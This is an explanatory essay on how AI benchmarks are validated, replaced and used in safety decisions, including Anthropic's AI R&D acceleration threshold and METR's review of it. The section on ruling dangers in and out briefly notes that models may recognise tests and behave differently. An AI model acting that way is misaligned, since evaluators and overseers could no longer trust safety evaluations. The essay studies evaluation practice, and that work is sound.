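In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models on four tests of common sense and on repaired versions of the same tests. They checked which versions better predicted results on eight other tasks, such as working out what a person with a false belief will think. Three of the repaired tests ranked the models much as the originals had and did not reliably predict better. The fourth, WinoWhat, changed the ranking, but it correlated less strongly with the false-belief task than the original did (0.35 compared with 0.88).

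Cleaning up faulty questions is worthwhile, but it does not by itself make scores more useful for choosing a model. Gevers and Daelemans checked the original and cleaned-up versions against other tests, some with fewer than 100 questions, so their study cannot show how well either version predicts real-world performance.

### What an average hides

An average score leaves out which questions each model got right. Item-level data include that information, along with the model's answers and how the grader scored them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish such data by default and introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

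Evaluators can use item-level data to find bad questions. A question's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between success on that question and the score on all the others. If the best models fail a question about liability caps on the drafting test and the weakest models pass it, the question has negative discrimination, and a lawyer should check whether the grading criteria rely on an outdated rule. In the OpenEval data, one MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weak questions, as its designers intended, but some remained after expert review.

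Item-level data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. One part of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, asks for simple deductions, such as what Emily is afraid of, given that she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. If the questions measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter. But when researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right, questions with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models therefore differed partly in which animals they tended to name.

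A firm that mainly writes leases could also use item-level data to compare models on lease clauses alone. This is useful even if the test's overall average is valid.

The main objection to publishing questions and answers is that it makes contamination easier. According to the paper, evaluators can respond by holding some questions back, restricting access or delaying publication, and developers can filter out questions they know about. A law firm would also have to remove its clients' confidential information. Cost is a weaker objection, since the responses already exist and mainly need converting, checking and storing.

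### A procedure for the drafting test

The firms would list a year's drafting assignments and sort them by contract type, clause type and difficulty. They would then draw assignments at random from each group, keep the original instructions even where these are vague, and record the kinds of work they left out. They should keep some assignments secret for later checks.

Next they would build the grader, and lawyers would test it by trying to get bad clauses accepted and seeing whether good but unusual ones fail, much as FrontierCode's developers did with code. They should also check that the grader rejects a blank page. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

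An AI judge's grading of drafting particularly needs checking. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal practice, researchers compared candidate judges with human experts on case analysis, legal consultation and drafting. The judge they preferred agreed best with the experts on the first two, but another model agreed more closely with the experts on drafting.

The human judges also have to agree with one another. Simple percentages overstate agreement, because two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

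$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of clauses on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers each accept 90 of 100 clauses and agree on 88. By chance they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.33.

Caban proposes minimums for a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two judges and missing ratings. The minimums are 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field may differ. High agreement is not enough, since lawyers trained at one firm may share a mistaken habit.

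For a human baseline, practising lawyers would do the same assignments, and other lawyers would grade the work without knowing who or what wrote each clause. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any important differences from the model's test. If the lawyers can consult old contracts and the model cannot, a gap between their scores does not reflect drafting skill alone. If experienced lawyers score only 60%, the criteria may be too strict or the instructions unclear.

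The firms would then collect outcomes for perhaps 12 models, including several close competitors. They would assign real work to the models at random, hide the models' names from the supervising lawyers, and record the share of clauses accepted and the time spent on corrections. Prompt writers should be free to adapt their prompts. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), people change their prompts to suit the model, so a comparison on fixed prompts may rank the models differently from a live trial.

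Finally, the firms would use those 12 models to work out a formula that predicts acceptance from test scores. Without changing the formula, they would publish predictions for models released later, before running trials of them. The test should predict acceptance better than release date or an average of existing benchmarks does.

### A frozen score tested at Meta

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, took this last step at Meta. They wanted to predict whether a change to a chatbot would make people use it more. A second model used the chatbot's responses in 4,832 fixed test cases to estimate whether the user would return within six hours. A formula fitted to past experiments converted those estimates into a prediction. The researchers froze the formula, then compared its predictions with the results of eight later experiments that randomly assigned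 each user a version of the chatbot.

The experiments provided 113 comparisons between two versions. The formula predicted a clear rise or fall in 75 of them. It was right in 58, and in the other 17 the experiment found no clear effect. Without the formula, the model's raw estimates gave 72 clear predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 pointed in the wrong direction, a problem that only the live experiments could reveal.

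Most of the improvement came from adding information to the formula about which chatbot used a model from a higher capability tier. When both were in the same tier, 25 of the formula's 42 predictions were right, compared with 23 of 40 for the raw estimates. The formula was therefore much less helpful for choosing between similar models. Li and colleagues also chose their analysis after the results were known, although the predictions came first. More use is also a questionable criterion, because people may return to a chatbot that wastes their time.

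### Whether outcome data are too slow and costly

Companies replace their models every few months, while a dispute over a badly drafted clause may take years to reach a court. By the time the firms had validated their test against court cases, nobody would be using the models in the study. This is a strong reason to use earlier outcomes, such as whether a supervising lawyer accepts or rejects a clause, which can be known within days. Meta's experiments took seven days. These early outcomes are still proxies, since a lawyer can miss a fault that a court would later find.

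If 12 models each draft 50 clauses and a lawyer earning $200 an hour spends an hour on each clause, the reviews cost $120,000. The firms can share that cost, and they don't have to repeat the full trial for every new model.

Small trials make a good test look worse than it is. With 50 clauses per model and an acceptance rate near 50%, each measured rate has a standard error of about 7 points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, even a test that matched them perfectly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.82 with the measured rates. Such a trial could be enough to identify a test that predicts nothing, but not to distinguish a good test from a slightly better one.

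A cheaper option is to compare the new test with a slower one that is closer to the job. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared generated benchmarks for particular occupations with scores from GDPval, in which experts judge the work. The average rank correlation was 0.67. But any faults in GDPval would affect the comparison, so this method cannot replace data on outcomes.

Validation also goes out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets whose questions came from different periods. Scores on older questions predicted later performance less accurately, and their usefulness declined gradually with age. The firms would therefore do better to run a small trial every few months than one large study.

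Even a live trial can miss problems that people notice when they use the system. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two candidate models that met the team's numerical standards on benchmarks and in a live experiment. In further testing, the models made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. The team added a benchmark of 19 cases and used it to choose later versions. The version it shipped passed all 19, but the team acknowledges that this is not independent evidence of quality, because it had used the same cases to select the model.

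The objection is strongest for benchmarks that researchers use only to compare training methods, because a rough ranking may be enough for that purpose. It is much weaker when a company cites a score as a reason to buy a model for real work. If the firms cannot afford a trial, they can still publish their test and claim only that one model did better than another on 200 drafting assignments.

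## How a field moves from one benchmark to the next

Good evidence for a new benchmark is seldom enough to make people switch to it. Buyers want to compare systems, so each company has a reason to report results on the same test as its rivals. A benchmark can therefore remain the headline metric for years after experts have stopped trusting it.

### Why no company wants to go first

An established benchmark has a long record of results, which lets people compare a new model with older ones. Engineers already have the software to run it, so producing another score takes little work. Buyers and journalists know its name. The first company to switch also tends to publish a lower score than its rivals, because replacement tests are usually harder.

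Suppose two companies, Larch and Poplar, each choose one coding benchmark for their next announcement. The table gives invented payoffs, with Larch's first and Poplar's second.

| | Poplar reports the old test | Poplar reports the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Larch reports the old test | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Larch reports the new test | 1, 4 | 5, 5 |

If both switch, buyers can trust the scores and each company earns 5 instead of 3. But a company that switches alone earns only 1, because buyers see a low score and have nothing to compare it with. If Larch thinks Poplar will switch with probability *q*, it gains by switching when

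$$5q + (1-q) > 4q + 3(1-q)$$

which means that *q* must be above two-thirds. Otherwise Larch does better to report a benchmark that both companies know is bad.

Larch could also report both scores. If running the second test takes away half a point, Larch gets 2.5 points when Poplar stays with the old test and 4.5 when it switches. Larch then only needs Poplar to be more likely than not to switch.

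Agreement is harder when one company benefits from the old test's faults. If Larch's model has memorized more of the answers than Poplar's, Larch might earn 6 while both companies stay with the old test. Larch would then lose by switching to the new one, even if Poplar promised to follow.

OpenAI took the first step when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It also urged its competitors to stop, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*.

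Companies often don't report results on the same tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading developers publish results on the benchmarks that show their models' strengths. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the result.

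Selective reporting of benchmarks may not distort estimates of model capability much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with ten they had never reported. Models seemed slightly more capable on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

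### How many benchmarks find users

Most new benchmarks are never used widely enough to become hard to replace. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 benchmarks for image and language tasks. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined.

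Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones to see what the popular ones had in common. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. A leaderboard may attract users, but people who build one probably also work harder to make the benchmark easy to run. The researchers estimated that the website they used held only about a third of all record-setting results, so some benchmarks that looked abandoned may have had users.

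Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to measure how far researchers on each task relied on a few datasets. If the task has *n* datasets, *xᵢ* is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average, then the Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly researchers use the datasets for a task. It is 0 when they use every dataset equally and 1 when they use only one. The median across tasks in 2020 was 0.60, the same as for five datasets with 58, 20, 10, 8 and 4 uses. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task's research community. The rise was weaker for language tasks.

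Researchers kept creating datasets for their own tasks but used them less than established ones. More than half of computer-vision communities took at least 71.9% of the datasets in their papers from other tasks. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the study.

The number of benchmarks has since grown rapidly. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) found 160 papers on language-model benchmarks from 2022, 5,277 from 2025 and 5,734 from the first eight months of 2026. These figures do not show how many people used the benchmarks. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that influence was still concentrated in a small group of organizations and countries. Popular benchmarks can also take years to decline. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical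 Retrieval* (2026) found that use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, a decade after the neural network's famous win.

Some fields, by contrast, never settle on a shared test. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on models for satellite images and similar data. The papers used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations. The field showed no sign of converging. Its Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly researchers use the available datasets, was 0.51. That is not far below the median that Koch and colleagues found, although the top three datasets in the five-dataset example account for 88% of uses. The coefficient can be high even when few papers have a test in common.

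### Whether benchmarks now wear out faster

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. In 2022, Ott and colleagues had already described quick saturation as especially marked in recent years.

In the best-known cases, the time models take to outgrow a benchmark has not steadily shortened. Models passed the human score on GLUE, released in 2018, in little more than a year. The top models' scores took about four years to bunch together on MMLU, released in 2020, and less than two on MMLU-Pro, released in 2024. These periods are not strictly comparable, because the GLUE figure measures the time to pass the human score and the other two measure the time for top scores to bunch together.

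Ulurmak and Kurban leave open whether benchmark lifetimes are getting shorter. They write that researchers would need a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated histories of scores, and estimates of uncertainty to settle the question. Without a fixed definition, someone could pick the end date that best fits the claim.

The comparison of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues cannot show how quickly benchmarks saturate, because it records only whether each one was saturated at the time of the study. A test from 2018 counts as saturated whether the top models' scores converged in 2019 or in 2025. The comparison also probably omits old tests that developers had already dropped, because benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports from 2022 to 2025.

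Averaging the lifetimes of worn-out benchmarks would also be misleading. Suppose that equal numbers of each year's benchmarks last one, two, three, four, five and six years. By the end of 2026, all those from 2018 have worn out, after 3.5 years on average. Of those from 2024, only the ones that lasted one or two years have worn out, so their average is 1.5 years. Lifetimes seem to have more than halved, although they have stayed the same.

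There is still a good reason to expect shorter lifetimes. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score rises from 10% to 90% when capability rises by 4.4/*α*, where *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. If the best models gain *v* units of capability a year, then

$$\text{years from 10\% to 90\%} \approx \frac{4.4}{\alpha v}$$

A benchmark lasts half as long when progress is twice as fast, unless its makers include a wider range of difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of capability have risen faster since reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that few benchmarks cover enough generations of models to test for a change of pace.

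*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) shows what suitable data might look like. It has scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, and defines a benchmark's power to separate models at time *t* as

$$D(t) = \text{standard deviation of scores of models released within } \Delta \text{ of } t$$

A benchmark's useful life could end when *D* stays close to the measurement error. But *D* also falls if the models become more alike. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top models of four companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, where a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes. A stall in scores can also be temporary. Of 1,079 score histories that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape, 241 looked most like a long stall followed by a burst of progress.

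To find out whether benchmark lifetimes are getting shorter, researchers could follow every benchmark from its release, including those that are still useful, and record which version each model took. They could then compare, across release years, the share of benchmarks that still separate the best models after one, two and three years. Fourteen benchmarks are too few for that comparison. On present evidence, shorter lifetimes are likely in programming and mathematics, where progress has clearly sped up, but unproven elsewhere.

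### Who starts a replacement and who pays for it

Four kinds of people or organizations commonly start a replacement:

| Who starts it | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original author | Dongarra with HPCG | knows the old test's faults and has the field's trust | may be reluctant to retire the old test |
| An industry consortium | SPEC | can move all its members together | members choose tests for their own products |
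| A leading user | OpenAI with SWE-bench Verified | is large enough for others to follow | can drop tests on which it does badly |
| A company with something to sell | Cognition with FrontierCode | has money and a reason to keep the test running | gains if its own products look good |

A consortium is best placed to solve Larch and Poplar's problem. When SPEC stops accepting results for an old suite, all its members lose the option of submitting them on the same day. A leading user of a benchmark can only set an example, and others may doubt its motives. The Stack reports that OpenAI announced its retraction of SWE-bench Pro while releasing a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's audit gave detailed evidence against the benchmark, but a company that chooses which benchmarks to audit can start with those it dislikes.

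Funding can create a conflict of interest even when the benchmark's maker has no model of its own. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and OpenAI paid for the work. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recount that the two organizations kept this secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and cited its FrontierMath score as part of the case for it. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft call the affair a scandal that undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. The affair does not show that OpenAI broke its promise or that the score was wrong. But because Epoch had not disclosed who paid and who had access, readers could not take the connection into account when they first saw the score.

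Good tests are expensive to build, so companies often end up paying for them. FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each to create, or over 6,000 hours in all. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, that work would cost at least $300,000. After that, someone still has to fix faults, run new models and replace leaked tasks.

Money for this later work is less certain. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, finds that maintenance is uneven and argues that it should count towards a benchmark's quality. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of hateful and toxic output, is scored with Perspective, a free Google service. Branford and Kraft note that the service is due to close. After that, researchers won't be able to score new models the way they scored old ones, even if they still have all the prompts.

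### Changing versions without losing the record

At a minimum, every score should carry the benchmark's version number, because a shared name can mislead. For example, scores from different releases of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, are not directly comparable. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of SWE-bench, also asks benchmark makers to register subsets, explain each revision and relate each version's results to those of the next.

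The owner should then run the same models on the old and new versions for a time. This lets companies report both scores, as Larch could, and shows how the two scales are related. When Cognition ran eight models on two versions of FrontierCode, their scores fell by between 9.1 and 26.5 points, so subtracting a fixed number would have been a poor way to convert old scores into new ones. The models run on both versions should also differ in strength and come from several developers. If no system has been run on both, a change in score between versions can't be used to measure progress.

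Benchmarks that replace questions regularly need a similar link. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest keeping some questions the same while refreshing others that developers cannot see in advance. The fixed questions connect one release to the next, but they have the most time to leak. Comparing a model's results on the two sets can give some warning of a leak.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) also recommends more overlap between organizations. It audited 71 dated pieces of evidence about AI progress. The evidence came from 16 sources, but a few contributed so much that it was only as varied as if it had come equally from 1.85 sources. If several groups tracked the same models over the years with different tests, they could estimate how much one group's methods bias the trend.

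Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers decide during a benchmark's design when they will revise, expand or retire it. A maker could promise, for instance, to retire a test after its top five models have been statistically tied near the ceiling for a year. If the models are tied far below the ceiling, the maker should first check the grader and, if the grader is sound, keep the test, because a later model may score higher. Publishing the rule makes it harder for a maker who also builds models to drop a test because a rival has taken the lead.

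*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), a proposal for comparing statistical methods, would let a field remove outdated parts of a benchmark by consensus. It also recommends sharing the raw simulated data so that results remain comparable with earlier ones when software changes. If people kept AI models' answers as well as their scores, they could regrade old models after finding a fault in the grader.

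### Power over research, and what benchmarks achieved

Some criticisms of benchmarks would still apply even with better version control. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares tests of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world. A test contains only the data that particular people chose, so it cannot represent language or vision as a whole. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but think researchers treat a few of them as milestones towards goals that those benchmarks cannot measure.

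If journals and conferences expect record scores, whoever owns the established tests influences what researchers work on. Koch and colleagues describe a cycle in which successful benchmarks bring prestige to elite institutions, and that prestige attracts more users to their benchmarks. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a privacy controversy. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether such institutions steer research towards their own interests.

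Branford and Kraft add that competing for the top scores has become so expensive that the rewards go increasingly to rich laboratories. They also cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Developers who follow such scores may neglect women and people outside the West.

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt agrees with many of these criticisms. But he argues that benchmarks still drove progress, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers often tested designs using little compute on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, then scaled up the best ones for ImageNet. More than 15,000 papers report CIFAR-10 results, and popular models rank in largely the same order on both datasets.

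Koch and colleagues point out that shared tests also let people without much money take part, because a richer institution has already paid for the data. These tests give researchers a quick way to agree on which ideas work. argmin makes the stronger claim that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation, so a common dataset fills much of the role that theory has in other fields.

Hardt concedes that the success of benchmarks is observed in hindsight. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet to see how much slower progress would have been, or whether researchers would have found something better. His case is strongest on the speed of progress, while the critics are more concerned with its direction. In an earlier study, Ott and colleagues compared the tasks that clinicians most wanted AI to take over with the available medical benchmarks. Help with documentation and administration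 was among the most urgent needs, but no benchmarks covered it.

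## Safety decisions that rest on benchmark scores

AI companies also use tests to decide which precautions a new model needs. The decision depends on how capable the model is, not on how it ranks against other models, because even the third-best model on the market may be dangerous.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company plans to take stronger precautions. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster progress leaves less time to check each new model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that under Anthropic's policy the threshold is reached if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress reaches twice the baseline rate.

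The pace of progress must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems. It also aims to find more ways around its models' safeguards than all the outside participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

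### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

The easiest way to rule out a dangerous capability is to test the model on simple versions of the dangerous work. A model that fails these almost certainly cannot do the real work. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the real work may be longer or need skills that the test leaves out.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its next model is dangerous, and 99% of dangerous models would pass the test. At first, only 20% of harmless models pass. A few years later, 95% of harmless models pass because they have improved.

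| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 95% | 2% | 10% |

The test is useful early on because most harmless models fail it, and a failure almost rules out that a model is dangerous. Once the test is saturated, nearly every model passes, so a pass leaves the company's estimate that the model is dangerous at the original 10%. The company no longer gets the reassurance of a failed test, but it has no new evidence of danger either.

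*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the result is reassuring only if the model really lacks them. Many tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working solutions, and a safety test with the same fault could make a dangerous model appear safe. A model that fails on its own may succeed with better tools or a skilled user. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

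### The cost of each mistake

If a benchmark score overstates a model's ability, a company restricts a harmless model, so customers wait longer for it and safety filters block legitimate questions from biologists. If the score understates the model's ability, the company releases a dangerous model without the precautions it needs.

Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of restricting a harmless model, and *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous one unprotected. Restrictions are worth their cost when

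$$pL > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If *L* is 99 times *C*, the company should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. In the example, the company can release a model that fails the early test. With the saturated test, the chance is above 1% whether a model passes or fails, so the company has to restrict every model or find other evidence.

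People can disagree widely about *L*. The company also bears much of *C* through lost sales, while the public would bear most of *L*, so the company has a reason to set its threshold for restrictions higher than the public would want.

### What companies use when the tests saturate

Trials with human volunteers come closest to measuring the danger, because they test what people achieve with a model's help, but they are slow. The laboratory trial with biology novices used models from mid-2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, developers had already released newer ones.

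In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Steady gains on separate steps can produce such a jump. A model that gets each step of a ten-step project right 70% of the time completes the project about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the project about 60% of the time.

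A correct judgement about a threshold also protects nobody if the precautions fail. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report revised an earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after the company discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use.

Companies can estimate research speed-up by surveying their own staff, which is quick and draws on people who use models that outsiders have never seen. But METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's survey for its February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the February report's case rested on evidence the public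 could not see, including this survey and Anthropic's internal tests.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff in informal polls estimated they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a personal gain does not speed up the whole company equally. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project as a whole is only about 1.8 times as fast.

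Companies can also count finished work instead of asking about it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. The amount of code rose eightfold, so these proportions are not fixed and other work does not strictly limit output.

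Kwa's conclusion depends on the new code being as useful per line as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. One reader of the note objected that making code easier to produce lets a team try more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

Experts can combine all this evidence and allow for its faults. But those who know a company's models best usually work there, and outside experts have recently been too cautious in their forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either before it looked at Anthropic's data.

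### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

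The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many benchmarks on one scale. METR divided the rate at which Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 by the rate before then. These are the main estimates, with an adjustment proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
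| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Ord's adjustment for one large training run | about 1.4 times |

Rodriguez explains Ord's objection in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Suppose, in simplified numbers, that a normal year used to add 10 points and the last year added 19. If 5 of those 19 points came from a jump that will not recur, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace.

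The researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check how strong the unpublished evidence is.

The index also covers tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Infobae also reports METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive by comparison. But leaving out unreleased models understates the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

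METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The pace without AI is one of the two baselines in Anthropic's policy, and twice the old pace is only about 1.7 times that baseline. METR's finding of "about twice as fast" does not by itself show that Anthropic had reached the threshold.

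The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the margin of error on the index stays proportional to the estimate, a company that acts as soon as it cannot rule out a doubling would act at an estimate of about 1.4. One that waits until the whole interval is above 2 would act at about 2.5.

### The August report and the redactions

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

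The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2, so reporting only that the figure was below the threshold made the evidence look more settled than it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

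Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are credible, and either could justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the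 full report, which would allow a second check without giving competitors the details.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position within days. On November 2, it warned in an amended stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a further filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

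As Zinner points out, the last two statements can both be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's direction. The policy allows for a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. Including expected doublings makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the trend will take its precautions late. Anthropic had already admitted in its November 2 filing that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

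But an expectation is harder to check than a score. The filing does not name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. If Anthropic gave dated forecasts to an outside body, that body could compare them with the finished models and judge how far to trust the next forecasts.

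The filing also does not announce which precautions will follow. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

### What governments can learn from public benchmarks

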